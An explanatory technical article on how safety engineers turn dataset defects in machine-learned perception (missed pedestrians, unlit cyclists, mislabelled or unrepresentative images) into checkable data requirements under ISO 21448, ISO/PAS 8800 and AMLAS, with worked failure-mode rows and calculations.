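# Deriving data requirements from dataset defects in safety analyses of machine-learned perception

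## Perception errors, dataset defects and data requirements

A perception component is the part of an automated vehicle or aircraft that turns sensor readings, usually camera images, into a description of the surroundings, such as where the pedestrians, road signs or runway are. Most such components are machine-learned models. Engineers collect images, annotators mark the pedestrians in them, and a training algorithm fits a model to the result, so nobody writes down rules for recognising a pedestrian. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that the training data stand in for a detailed specification of safe behaviour, so a flaw in the data can have the same consequences as a flaw in a specification. Safety engineers respond by deriving data requirements. They look for ways a dataset could be defective, work out which accidents each defect could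 contribute to, and write down what the dataset must contain to prevent that.

### From a missed pedestrian to a hazard

An object detector, a common kind of perception model, takes an image and returns a list of objects, each with a bounding box (a rectangle around the object), a class such as "pedestrian" or "cyclist", and a confidence score. Later processing converts the box into a position relative to the vehicle. A detector can miss an object (a false negative), report one that is not there (a false positive), or get the class or position wrong.

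Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, examined how missed pedestrians affect a car approaching a crossing at 60 km/h. They require the detector to identify everyone on or close to the crossing by the time the car is 50 m away, the distance they allow for a comfortable stop. Steady braking at their assumed rate of 20 km/h per second takes only about 25 m, so the 50 m includes a margin. The camera delivers 30 images a second and the next component ignores single-frame changes, so one missed frame does no harm, and they tolerate one miss in five. But if the detector keeps missing a person in consecutive frames, the car will not brake for them.

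False positives make the car brake unnecessarily, which is also hazardous if another vehicle is following closely. Burton still argues for accepting some of them in exchange for fewer misses. A plausibility check can reject a bounding box that appears in only one frame, but recovering a pedestrian who was never detected may require a second source of information, such as radar.

### Scoring a detector

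Testers decide whether a predicted box is correct by computing its intersection over union (IoU) with the box an annotator drew. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the annotated box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size is 10 pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. This counts as a match under the usual threshold of 0.5. If the prediction is another 10 pixels to the right, the IoU falls to 0.33, and the tester records both a missed pedestrian and a false alarm.

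Suppose the test images contain ten annotated pedestrians, and the detector returns ten boxes, eight of which match. Its recall, the share of annotated pedestrians it found, is 80%, so its miss rate is 20%. Its precision, the share of its boxes that match, is also 80%.

These figures depend on the minimum confidence score at which a box counts as a detection. Average precision removes that dependence. It is the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted while working down a list of boxes ranked by confidence. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of that area over all classes. *mAP@50* uses an intersection-over-union (IoU) threshold of 0.5, while the stricter *mAP@50:95* averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) lists both as standard measures for runway detectors.

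A single mAP figure is convenient for ranking models but not much use for a safety argument, because it does not separate dangerous errors from tolerable ones and it averages over conditions in which a detector may perform very differently. Gauerhof and colleagues measured a miss rate, averaged over a range of false-alarm levels, of 7.5% for unobstructed pedestrians 200 to 400 pixels tall and 46.8% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. Safety engineers therefore score a detector separately on each slice, which is a subset of the data that shares some condition, such as small pedestrians or rain.

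### Why it matters which dataset has the defect

During training, the algorithm compares the model's output with the annotator's label and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference. If an annotator overlooked a pedestrian, training penalises the model for detecting that pedestrian. After enough such cases, the model learns to miss similar pedestrians, which is why Gauerhof and colleagues trace false negatives back to unlabelled people in the training images. Imprecise bounding boxes in the training data also harm detectors; *FMG-Det* (2025) reports a significant drop in performance.

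Developers keep other data back from training. AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine-learned components, distinguishes three sets: development data to build the model, internal test data to choose between candidate models, and separate verification data to check the model independently. The names vary between sources. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls the three sets training, validation and test data, and some papers use "development" for the validation set.

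A defect in the development data can cause an error. A defect in the verification data can hide an error the model already has, but it cannot change the model. In the earlier example, the detector missed two of the ten recorded pedestrians, a miss rate of 20%. If the images also contained two people whom neither the annotators nor the detector noticed, the true miss rate would be four out of twelve, or 33%.

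In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) measured how much label defects can affect detector scores. They had crowdworkers re-annotate four well-known image datasets, then scored the same detectors against the old and new labels. On KITTI, a German driving dataset, the RT-DETR-L detector fell from 78.5 to 27.3 on the strict mAP measure. This drop needs cautious interpretation because KITTI's creators deliberately marked some regions "don't care" and left the objects there unlabelled, whereas the re-annotation counts them. The drop on COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, was from 52.4 to 47.2, which is probably closer to how much an ordinary test set overstates performance.

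Some scores rose instead. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector that takes class names as text, went from 29.2 to 39.4 on KITTI, most likely because some of its supposed false alarms were real objects. The models whose scores fell sharply had been trained on KITTI's own labels. When one annotation process produces both the development and the verification data, a model can learn to ignore the same objects that the test does not count and still score very well.

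### Coverage, labelling and representativeness

Whether a dataset is good enough depends on the system's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, such as places, weather, light, speeds and traffic, in which it is designed to work. In the crossing example, the ODD is UK roads in daylight and variable weather, so a lack of night images would not be a defect. If the ODD were extended to include night driving, the same dataset would be deficient.

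A dataset has a coverage defect when it has no samples of a condition inside the ODD, or too few to learn from or test with. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a dataset with no night scenes for a car that will drive at night, and one with only a few images of obstacles close to the vehicle.

A labelling defect is a missing, wrong or inconsistent record of what a sample shows. Such defects are not rare, even in datasets that researchers have used for years. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) re-examined the pedestrians in KITTI and found at least 18% of the labels missing or inaccurate. Their later study of four datasets (2026) found that, across all objects, missing boxes were the main problem and wrong classes were rare. When only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators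 largely agreed are counted, however, misplaced boxes outnumber missing ones in three of the four datasets. The overlooked objects are mostly small, and pedestrians who appear small are often distant, which is a problem for a requirement that applies at 50 m.

A dataset has a representativeness defect when the proportions, sensor, place or period of its samples differ from those in operation. For example, a dataset of crossings filmed from a bus windscreen would have this defect if the product were a low-slung car. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats representativeness as separate from accuracy and completeness because representativeness concerns the whole distribution of the data. An inspector can't check a dataset's proportions by looking at one image, as they could with a label.

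A dataset can be representative without having adequate coverage. If fog occurs in one hour of driving per thousand, a proportional sample of 10,000 images contains about ten foggy ones, far too few to learn from. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) treats representativeness and coverage as two coupled checks under EASA's guidance. Engineers first set a target distribution for each ODD parameter and compare the data with it, then examine whether pairs of parameter values occur together.

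One image set can have all three defects. Suppose a car will meet 30% of its pedestrians at night, but none of the 10,000 images of crossings in its dataset shows night. This is a coverage defect. Only 2% of the images show rain, although it rains for 15% of driving time in the city where the car will operate. Those 200 images may be enough to learn from, but their proportion is too low. Of the 6,000 pedestrians in the images, 300 have no bounding box, which is a labelling defect.

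Repairing one defect can create or worsen another. If the team adds 10,000 night images, annotators will probably overlook more people in them than in daytime images, and half the set will now show night. The extra night images may be useful in development data, for which Gauerhof and colleagues require comparable numbers of samples for each relevant class and feature. In verification data, they distort the measured miss rate. If the detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% by night, the overall miss rate is 2% on the original set and 11% on the enlarged one, assuming equally many pedestrians per image. In operation, with 30% night, the rate would be 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 20% = 7.4%. Burton points out that a failure rate counted over test samples treats each sample as equally likely, so it approximates the real rate only if the samples follow the distribution of the ODD.

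### Failure analysis and the safety argument

Classical safety engineering deals mostly with faults, such as a severed cable or a software bug. But a detector trained without night scenes can miss a pedestrian in the dark even when it runs exactly as its developers built it. Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the subject of the road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, covers this sort of risk. In SOTIF, a functional insufficiency is a weakness in the system's specification or performance, as distinct from a fault. A triggering condition is a condition of the driving scenario, such as darkness, that causes this weakness to produce hazardous behaviour. In Burton's account, limited training data leave an insufficiency in the model, a triggering condition then causes a wrong output, and the vehicle acts unsafely if no later processing step catches that output.

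Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a much older technique, which reliability engineers developed for military equipment in the middle of the twentieth century. The analysts go through a system part by part, ask how each part could fail, and record every answer as a row in a worksheet. Layouts differ between companies, but a row usually has these columns, filled in here for the missing night images:

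| Column | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Item or function | Pedestrian detection |
| Failure mode | Detector misses pedestrians at night |
| Cause | Development data contain no night images |
| Effect | Car does not brake and hits a pedestrian |
| Rating | Scores for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection |
| Countermeasure | Collect and label night images |
| Check | Count the night images; measure the miss rate on the night slice |

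Analysts disagree about where the dataset belongs in such a row. Burton enters the model's error first and treats the data as a cause, as above, while Abbaspour and colleagues make the labelling error or the omitted scenario itself the failure mode. The second layout keeps attention on the data but puts more steps between the failure mode and the accident. Abbaspour and colleagues also acknowledge that FMEA may overlook interactions, such as the one between night images and careless labelling, because analysts consider one failure at a time.

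The worksheet is an input to a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. It breaks a large claim ("the car is acceptably safe at crossings") into smaller ones until each rests on evidence a reviewer can inspect, such as a test result or an audit of labels.

Traceability holds the argument together. Every requirement has a recorded link upward to the reason it exists and downward to the check that shows whether the system or dataset meets it. Gauerhof and colleagues require the detector to place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position. From this they derive a rule for annotators: each box must enclose the whole pedestrian. If a box cuts off an arm, a model could match the box, pass the test, and still be more than 50 cm out. Without that link the rule looks like fussiness, and a project under time pressure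 might drop it. (EASA also uses "traceability" for something else, the ability to follow an item of data through sampling, labelling and processing.)

### The chain from hazard to evidence

These pieces form a chain of six links. For the crossing, most of the links come from Gauerhof and colleagues, though they argue the fourth in prose without a worksheet. The sixth is an example of a check that would fit.

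1. Hazard: the car fails to stop for a pedestrian on the crossing.
2. Safety requirement: the car shall stop at the crossing if a pedestrian is crossing.
3. Model requirement: from 50 m away, the detector shall identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, missing each in no more than one frame in five.
4. Defect row: annotators left some pedestrians unmarked, so the model learns to pass over similar ones and produces false negatives.
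5. Data requirement: every pedestrian in the data shall have a correct label.
6. Verification evidence: a second team re-annotates a random sample of the images and records how many pedestrians the original labels lacked.

The fifth link is hard to write because no large dataset is likely to meet a literal requirement for "every pedestrian". After Penquitt and colleagues had KITTI annotated repeatedly, with at least 11 people judging each object, expert reviewers still found 11.6% of the visible objects missing. A usable data requirement therefore needs a tolerance, justified from the model requirement two links above it.

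## What ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and AMLAS require of a dataset

Engineers have to work out such tolerances themselves, because the standards and guidance they follow specify which activities to carry out and which documents to produce, but rarely how many samples are enough or how many label errors are acceptable. These texts are good evidence of what committees and researchers agreed to ask for, but that agreement does not establish that following them makes a detector safer.

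### An early proposal for ISO 26262

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. Its software part assumes that programmers work from a complete specification, so that reviewers can check each stage of the work against the one before. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) went through that part requirement by requirement to see what would still apply to a machine-learned component. They counted the recommended methods, giving more weight to strongly recommended ones. Without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods remained usable, even for an interpretable model. With a specification but an uninterpretable model, almost all the testing methods remained usable, but only about a quarter of the verification methods did.

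Salay and Czarnecki rejected a training set as a substitute for a specification because it is a finite list of examples, whereas a specification covers every input to which it applies. They proposed that engineers specify what they can of the component's behaviour (for instance, that nothing over eight feet tall is a pedestrian) and write requirements for the dataset. Developers would then have to verify the dataset against those requirements and quantify its uncertainty, including any differences between the training and test distributions.

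They also wanted coverage to depend on risk, with more samples of the inputs where an error would do the most harm, so that the error rate would be lowest there. A dataset like this might contain far more examples of children stepping out between parked cars than an ordinary week of driving would. The proposal had no official standing, but AMLAS and ISO/PAS 8800 later also included written dataset requirements and a check of the data against them.

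### ISO 21448: triggering conditions and offline training

ISO 21448, published in June 2022, illustrates a triggering condition with an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes (ISO, 2022). The triggering condition is the set of circumstances that led to the mistake, and the functional insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception. The hazard requires both, so a gap in the training data can go unnoticed until the car encounters a triggering condition.

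A functional insufficiency can lie in the specification or in the performance. The standard's example of a specification gap is an uncommon road sign that the system cannot process because nobody included it. When a learned component's dataset has no images of a sign, the remedy depends on why they are missing. If the specification omits the sign, the team has to add it there before collecting images, but if the sign was listed and the collectors failed to find one, only the dataset needs work.

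ISO 21448 also separates the detector's error from the vehicle's behaviour. An insufficiency in one element leads to an "output insufficiency", which may be hazardous alone or only in combination with errors elsewhere. A worksheet row that ends at "detector misses pedestrian" is therefore unfinished, because radar might still detect the pedestrian. A condition counts only as a "potential triggering condition" until someone has shown that it can cause the hazardous reaction. Many rows about datasets begin at this stage, for example when analysts suspect that there are too few rain images but nobody has measured the effect.

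The standard has less on data than this vocabulary might suggest. Clause 7, on identifying insufficiencies and triggering conditions, has headings for planning algorithms, sensors and actuators, and misuse, but none for training data. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), a paper from the self-driving truck developer Torc, quotes the passages that do concern learning. Engineers need to identify possible insufficiencies in the "specification of machine learning" and in the "measurement data for machine learning". Section D.2.5 describes the need to analyse the offline training process, which finishes before the vehicle goes into service. Annex D is informative, so it offers guidance but adds no requirements for conformity. The standard's predecessor (ISO, 2019) also placed offline training in an informative annex.

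### ISO/PAS 8800: the dataset lifecycle

In December 2024, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), gave data its own clause. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components and builds on the concepts in Annex D.2 of ISO 21448. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue sooner than a full international standard because it needs less agreement. It does not cover hazard analysis, so the first two links of the chain, the hazard and the vehicle's safety requirement, have to come from work under the older standards.

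Clause 11 covers data. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, restates its requirements for BSI, the British standards body. Developers must:

- define a lifecycle for their datasets that includes gathering, creation, safety analysis, verification, validation, management and maintenance;
- allow for repeated changes to the data when the AI safety requirements change or the deployed system shows a weakness;
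- identify the properties of the dataset that bear on safety, and use them throughout the lifecycle;
- analyse the dataset for possible insufficiencies, their root causes and their potential to violate an AI safety requirement;
- write dataset requirements that address those insufficiencies and specify countermeasures to prevent or mitigate them;
- keep the dataset requirements traceable to the AI safety requirements.

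An "AI safety requirement" corresponds to the model requirement in the chain from hazard to evidence, and a "dataset insufficiency" is a dataset defect. The analysis that clause 11 requires therefore produces a defect, its root cause, the requirement it could violate and a countermeasure, which together make up most of a failure-mode row. However, Hawkins's list includes no requirement to use FMEA or to rate the rows, so two teams could both conform and still produce analyses that are hard to compare.

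The reference lifecycle places the safety analysis before requirements development, followed by design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. An example in UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* shows why the order matters. The specification is incomplete, so the training set contains no images of a certain type of animal, which the vehicle then meets on the road. A team that began by collecting data and checked it against the same specification would miss the gap. Starting with the analysis makes the team ask which objects are missing and why. The team then corrects the specification, adds a requirement for images of the animal, plans how to obtain them, and checks that they arrive with correct labels.

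ISO/PAS 8800 also links triggering conditions to data. Hawkins explains that engineers must either trace each refined AI safety requirement to the safety requirements the component received from the vehicle, to assumptions or to critical scenarios, or show that it addresses the influencing factors or root causes behind functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. For example, if low sun is a triggering condition for missed pedestrians, the team can write an AI safety requirement for performance in low sun, and then a dataset requirement for images taken in low sun.

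The clause does not specify how many such images the team needs. ISO explains in the introduction that the range of AI applications and the pace of change make it impossible to give detailed requirements for achieving an acceptably low risk. Abbaspour and colleagues, of the chipmaker Qualcomm, regard the existing standards as high-level guidance and propose measurable dataset requirements to supplement them. The text may also change, as ISO had marked the document "to be revised" in its catalogue by June 2026.

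### AMLAS stage 3, step by step

AMLAS is guidance rather than a standard. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides assurance work into six stages, the third of which is data management. It calls each document or dataset an artefact and gives it a letter. Stage 3 starts from the model's safety requirements (artefact H) and a template for a safety argument (artefact R), and has four activities.

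| Activity | What the team does | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Define data requirements | Derives requirements for the data from the model requirements and justifies them | L: data requirements; M: justification report |
| 7. Generate data | Collects, preprocesses and augments samples | N: development data; O: internal test data; P: verification data; Q: data generation log |
| 8. Validate data | Compares the three datasets with the data requirements | S: validation results |
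| 9. Build the argument | Fills in the template, R | T: data argument |

In activity 6, the team writes requirements under four criteria. Relevance is the extent to which the data match the domain and equipment of the intended system. For instance, a requirement that sensor positions resemble those on the vehicle rules out aerial views of the road. Completeness is how well the data cover the measurable ways operating conditions vary. A car that drives at all hours might need samples taken in sunlight, under cloud, on rural roads lit by headlights and under urban street lighting.

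Accuracy mainly concerns labels. Hawkins and colleagues start from a requirement to locate pedestrians within 50 cm and derive the rule that annotators record each pedestrian's position as the point of the body closest to the roadway. Gauerhof and colleagues start from the same 50 cm but derive the rule that annotators draw a box around the whole pedestrian. Both rules are sensible, but a dataset that mixed them would be inconsistent. Because the same model requirement can lead to different data requirements, the justification report has to explain the team's choice.

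Hawkins and colleagues support their concern about labels with a medical study by Krause and colleagues. A model's errors fell by 30% when majority-vote labels from three retinal specialists were replaced with labels the same specialists had agreed on through adjudication. In their short account of the study, Hawkins and colleagues do not make clear whether the model improved or whether the better test labels counted more of its existing answers as correct.

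Balance is the distribution of samples across classes and across features such as weather or a person's sex. A dataset with equal class sizes can still be skewed on a feature. The guidance cites a kidney-failure model that doctors would use for both men and women, although 93.6% of its training data came from men.

In Activity 7, the team produces datasets to meet the requirements. It may reuse existing data, collect its own, or add simulated and altered images where real ones are too dangerous or expensive to obtain. The data generation log records decisions and compromises, such as filming from an experimental car that differs slightly from the product. The people who gather the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail. They hide the results from the developers, who could otherwise train the model to handle a particular failing image without correcting the broader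 weakness behind it.

Activity 8 shows how large a complete dataset can become. Hawkins and colleagues take a classifier for 43 types of road sign and divide the conditions into seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, meaning how much of the sign is hidden. That gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, so even ten images of each would require 168,560 images. Hawkins and colleagues accept that most practical systems cannot cover every combination, but teams must find the gaps and explain why they are not a problem for the model's safety.

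This is a reasonable concession, since a team can't safely film children running in front of fast cars. But the guidance doesn't limit how many shortfalls a team can excuse with an explanation, so a team under pressure could explain shortfalls instead of fixing them. To check accuracy, the team can have several annotators agree on each label, ask experts to inspect a random sample, or use diverse sources so that a systematic error in one of them can be detected.

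In activity 9, the team assembles the results into an argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format for safety cases. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, keep the four activities of the 2021 guidance and set out the lower claims individually:

- **G3.1:** The data used to develop and verify the model are sufficient.
  - **G3.2:** The data requirements are sufficient to make a model that meets its safety requirements possible. Evidence: the justification report, M.
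  - **G3.3:** The data satisfy the data requirements.
    - **G3.4:** They meet the relevance requirements. Evidence: relevance results in S.
    - **G3.5:** They meet the completeness requirements. Evidence: completeness results in S.
    - **G3.6:** They meet the accuracy requirements. Evidence: accuracy results in S.
    - **G3.7:** They meet the balance requirements. Evidence: balance results in S.

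G3.2 deliberately claims only that a good model is possible, because good data cannot guarantee one. It is also the weak point of the argument. If nobody thought of low winter sun, the completeness requirements will omit it, validation will show no gap, and G3.3 will still hold. Only the justification report could reveal the omission, and it is usually based on expert review and statistical analysis.

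The argument, including its claims about balance and completeness, applies to all three datasets. Yet Paterson and colleagues write, in their account of model verification, that verification data need not be balanced or complete and will tend to contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases. A team that applied the same balance requirement to all three datasets would have to reject a well-designed verification set. Writing separate requirements for each dataset avoids this contradiction, though the template does not make this step explicit.

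### Working down from the model and up from the defect

In AMLAS, the team mostly works downward from what the model must do to the data that would make it possible, then checks whether it has those data. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the same traceability between model and data, but also an analysis that works upward from a possible dataset defect to the model requirement it could violate.

Analysts tend to find different data requirements in each direction. Suppose the detector must identify pedestrians 50 m away in any daylight. A team working downward would list the lighting conditions and require samples of each. An analyst working upward might look at the annotation process and notice that the labelling software displays images at half resolution. Annotators would then overlook distant pedestrians, the model would learn to ignore them, and the car would violate the 50 m requirement. A team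 is unlikely to derive the resulting data requirement, that annotators work at full resolution, from the model requirement alone.

Upward analysis can miss defects too, because it finds only those that someone thinks to ask about. It can also produce a long list of flaws that do not affect safety. The traceability rule helps with this, because analysts have no safety reason to write a data requirement for a defect they cannot connect to any AI safety requirement.

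AMLAS does include some upward steps. Hawkins and colleagues require a safety analysis of the model's outputs, which may reveal new failure modes. They also describe a team that finds more errors in bright sunlight during internal testing and then collects more sunlit images. But both steps start from the model's behaviour, so neither is likely to expose pedestrians missing from both the development and test labels, as in KITTI.

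Hawkins does not demonstrate both directions on one system. The BSI example, a stop-sign detector, derives data requirements from model requirements under the four AMLAS criteria, but it contains no dataset safety analysis, which clause 11 requires. Hawkins acknowledges that the example does not address every requirement. It does show that AMLAS can supply the downward half of clause 11, the derivation from model requirements. This is not independent confirmation, because Hawkins is the lead author of the AMLAS guidance and sits on the British committee that mirrors ISO's.

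### Fitting the four criteria to the three defect types

The AMLAS criteria describe what good data should be like. They overlap with the defect types, which describe what can go wrong in a dataset, but the two do not match one to one.

| AMLAS criterion | Nearest defect type | Where the fit is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Representativeness | Covers sensor and place well, but not proportions |
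| Completeness | Coverage | Depends on which conditions the team listed |
| Accuracy | Labelling | Also includes errors in the samples, such as sensor drift |
| Balance | Coverage and representativeness | Can repair a coverage defect while making proportions less realistic |

Accuracy is the easiest to match to this terminology. Relevance corresponds to most of what the terminology calls representativeness, although the examples in the guidance concern equipment and location. A team could satisfy those examples with ten-year-old footage from the right camera on the right roads, and the dataset would still lack the electric scooters that have appeared since.

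Balance is the hardest of these properties to specify. If a team collects equal numbers of images for four levels of rain (none, light, moderate and heavy), three quarters of the images show rain. Like the extra night images in the earlier example, this helps in development data but misrepresents how often the condition occurs. The risk-based coverage that Salay and Czarnecki proposed would produce a different distribution, with the most images where mistakes are most dangerous. If a data requirement specifies only a "balanced" or "representative" dataset, the collectors have to guess which of these distributions the safety engineers meant.

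No AMLAS artefact is meant to reproduce operational proportions. The data requirements tend to make the development and internal test data more balanced, and the verification team seeks out difficult cases. A team that needs the miss rate on the road therefore has to reweight the results by slice, as in the night-driving calculation, or collect another dataset in operational proportions.

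## Desk analyses: from a dataset defect to a failure-mode row and a requirement

Engineers can settle many of these ambiguities before collecting any images if they write each failure-mode row precisely enough to produce a requirement. The following example and its numbers are invented. A car in right-hand traffic is about to turn right at a city junction, by day or night. It uses a side camera and a detector to find cyclists coming from behind who will ride straight on. The hazard is that the car turns across a cyclist's path.

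The vehicle's safety requirement is that the car shall not start its turn if a cyclist could reach the crossing point within four seconds. A cyclist at 25 km/h covers about 28 m in that time. The model requirement is therefore to detect cyclists within 30 m, with a miss rate of at most 10%, measured separately by day and by night. A cyclist reported as a pedestrian counts as a miss.

### Building a coverage row

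**Item.** The row has to name one dataset and its version, because the same shortage causes different harm in development data than in verification data. Here the item is release 3 of the development data.

**Failure mode.** The analyst should describe the defect specifically enough that a colleague could check the description against the dataset, for example "only 40 of the 12,000 annotated cyclists are riding at night without lights" rather than "poor night data".

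The **Cause** column explains why the dataset has the defect. The collection plan listed "night" and "cyclist" as separate conditions and set no target for unlit cyclists, so the drivers met both targets on well-lit roads full of commuters with bike lamps. The same plan has probably left other combinations empty too, so this column is worth filling in carefully.

The **Effect** entry lists the steps from the dataset to the hazard: the detector misses unlit cyclists, no other sensor covers that side of the car, and the car turns into the cyclist's path. Each step is a claim that someone can dispute. The first is only a hypothesis until the team measures the miss rate on unlit cyclists, and the team should label it as one in the row.

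**Countermeasure and check.** Most analysts would write "collect more images of unlit cyclists at night" and "review the dataset". Neither entry tells anyone when the work is finished. A requirement describes the finished dataset instead:

> The development data shall contain at least 1,500 different cyclists riding at night without lights, within 30 m of the camera, recorded at 60 or more junctions.

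The requirement specifies "different" people so that collectors cannot count 1,500 frames of one person, and it sets the number of junctions so that they cannot park at a single corner with a group of volunteers.

The team must also justify the threshold. Suppose it trains the detector on growing subsets of the data, finds that the night miss rate on the internal test data falls below 10% at about 1,200 unlit cyclists, and adds a margin to set the threshold at 1,500. A desk analysis alone can't establish that number, so the first draft of the requirement usually has a provisional threshold and a note of the experiment whose result will replace it.

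The owner is the head of data collection, who can send the cars out again. Someone else should check the dataset. Here an inspector finds 1,612 cyclists tagged as unlit, looks at every one and finds that 58 have working lights. The remaining 1,554 are enough to meet the requirement. The night miss rate is evidence for the separate model requirement. If the dataset meets its requirement and the detector still misses too many unlit cyclists, the required count was too low or the misses have another cause.

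### A labelling row and a representativeness row

The same detector gives two more rows, also constructed.

| Column | Labelling | Representativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Item | All three datasets | Verification data |
| Failure mode | Many cyclists waiting with a foot on the ground have the class "pedestrian" | The images come from a camera 2.1 m above the road; the car's camera is at 0.9 m |
| Cause | The labelling guide defines a cyclist as someone "riding" a bicycle | The team reused an archive from a delivery-van project |
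| Effect | The detector reports a pedestrian, the car predicts walking pace, and it turns as the cyclist sets off | The van's camera sees over parked cars, so the measured miss rate is too low and the team releases an unsafe detector |
| Countermeasure | Rewrite the guide and relabel | Film new verification data from the car |
| Requirement | Anyone astride a bicycle shall have the class "cyclist". In the verification data, at most 2% of cyclists within 30 m may have a wrong class or no label | The camera shall be within 5 cm of its production position. The share of partly hidden cyclists shall be within 5 percentage points of the share in pilot drives |
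| Owner | Head of annotation | Head of verification |
| Check | A second team labels a random sample without seeing the first labels | Compare mounting records and the two shares |

The 2% label tolerance comes from the model requirement. If the team accepts a measured miss rate of up to 8%, and the detector misses every cyclist whom the annotators mislabelled, the true miss rate is at most 0.98 × 8% + 2% = 9.84%, just inside the limit. This worst case is a reasonable assumption because the detector was trained on labels made with the same faulty guide. The calculation covers only the verification data. The team would need an experiment to determine how many wrong labels are acceptable in the development data.

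Suppose the second team finds 31 wrong labels in a sample of 1,000 cyclists. With an error rate of 3.1%, the dataset fails, so the annotators relabel it and the checkers draw a fresh sample. The check depends on the two teams working independently. *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (Radlak, Szczepankiewicz and colleagues, 2020) describes an illustrative lane-marking project in which an analyst discovers that the second set of annotations is the first set shifted by a constant offset. The two sets would agree very well, but their agreement would not be evidence that the labels are correct.

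The 5-point tolerance in the representativeness row is also based on a calculation. Suppose that by day the detector misses 5% of fully visible cyclists and 20% of partly hidden ones. Partly hidden cyclists make up 12% of cyclists in the van archive and 31% in the pilot drives, so the overall miss rate would be 6.8% on the archive, within the 8% limit, but 9.65% on the pilot drives, above the limit. A 5-point error in the share of partly hidden cyclists would change the miss rate by only 0.75 points. The team can still consider the archive for development data, where extra views of cyclists may help.

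This row also shows a weakness in the model requirement. A detector can meet the average limit of 10% and still miss one in five partly hidden cyclists, who may be the cyclists in most danger. The analyst should send that problem back to whoever wrote the requirement.

### Rows about the dataset and rows about the process

Analysts can write the failure mode as a defect in the dataset, such as "waiting cyclists have the class 'pedestrian'", or as a defect in the process that made it, such as "the labelling guide is ambiguous". The choice determines what counts as evidence. A dataset row requires a count, a measurement or a re-annotation, while a process row requires records that people carried out a step properly, such as an approved guide and the annotators' test results.

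Correcting a process can remove defects that nobody has noticed. But even a well-run process can produce a bad dataset, for instance when annotators follow an approved guide that is wrong. A safety case therefore needs some evidence about the dataset itself, however good the process records are.

The pedestrian-detection table in Burton's causal model belongs on the product side. Beside each model error and its cause, it gives a measure for design time and one for operation, each with a metric. These are the entries in the published excerpt that concern data most directly:

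| Error | Cause | Design-time measure and metric | Operation-time measure and metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | Under-specification; too little oversight | Balanced training set; coverage of the ODD model | None |
| False negative | Under-specification; too little oversight | Balanced training set; coverage of the ODD model | Comparison with other sensor data; diagnostic coverage |
| False positive | Distributional shift | None | Out-of-distribution detection; diagnostic coverage |

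Diagnostic coverage is the proportion of errors that the operation-time measure catches. The table's main strength is that it pairs every measure with a metric, so an analyst can see what to measure. But it contains no thresholds. Burton leaves the number of images, the detection rate and the permitted position error for each project to set, and does not define "balanced".

The last row is debatable. Distributional shift means operating conditions differ from those in the training data. If the shift develops after the car goes on sale, no design-time measure can remove it entirely. But training data from the wrong camera would also produce a shift, and better data would remove that shift before release. The excerpt has no row for wrong labels.

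Torc's ML FMEA, which the company's engineers wrote with a colleague from the testing firm TÜV Rheinland, adapts process FMEA, a method factories use to analyse production steps. It treats model development as a production line with eleven steps. Five cover requesting data, gathering it, loading it into storage, checking its quality and preparing it for training. Three more cover training, tuning and analysing the model, and the last three cover deploying it, validating it and studying how it performs in use.

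Making data requests a separate step is a good idea because many coverage defects begin there. The collection plan that omitted unlit cyclists would fail at this first step, before collection began. Other entries concern collection so slow that the seasons change before training, and a test set derived from data the developers have already used.

The template comes with generic failure modes, causes and best practices filled in. To connect each row to a hazard, the team adds the effect on the vehicle, the ratings, the recommended actions and an owner.

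In the preprocessing rows, the guide words "missing", "incorrect" and "too little" all lead to the same generic failure mode, insufficient preprocessing. The causes are poor handling of missing values, wrong scaling and inadequate feature engineering (the preparation of input variables for the model). For wrong scaling, the template recommends automating the feature engineering, which could repeat the error. For inadequate feature engineering, it recommends documenting every transformation, which helps trace a mistake afterwards but does not prevent it.

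A team would have to turn such entries into checkable requirements, such as "Every image shall enter training with pixel values between 0 and 1, and the loading script shall reject any image with values outside that range."

Torc left a demonstration of the method's benefits to future work. A follow-up paper, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, April 2026), applied the method to an autonomous vehicle and a humanoid robot. It added a "Step Zero" for defining the problem and analysing hazards at system level, and a step for constructing ground truth, meaning the labels or other signals from which a model learns. Both additions fill gaps, since the original eleven steps did not begin from a hazard and had no separate step for annotation, where the mislabelled cyclists originate.

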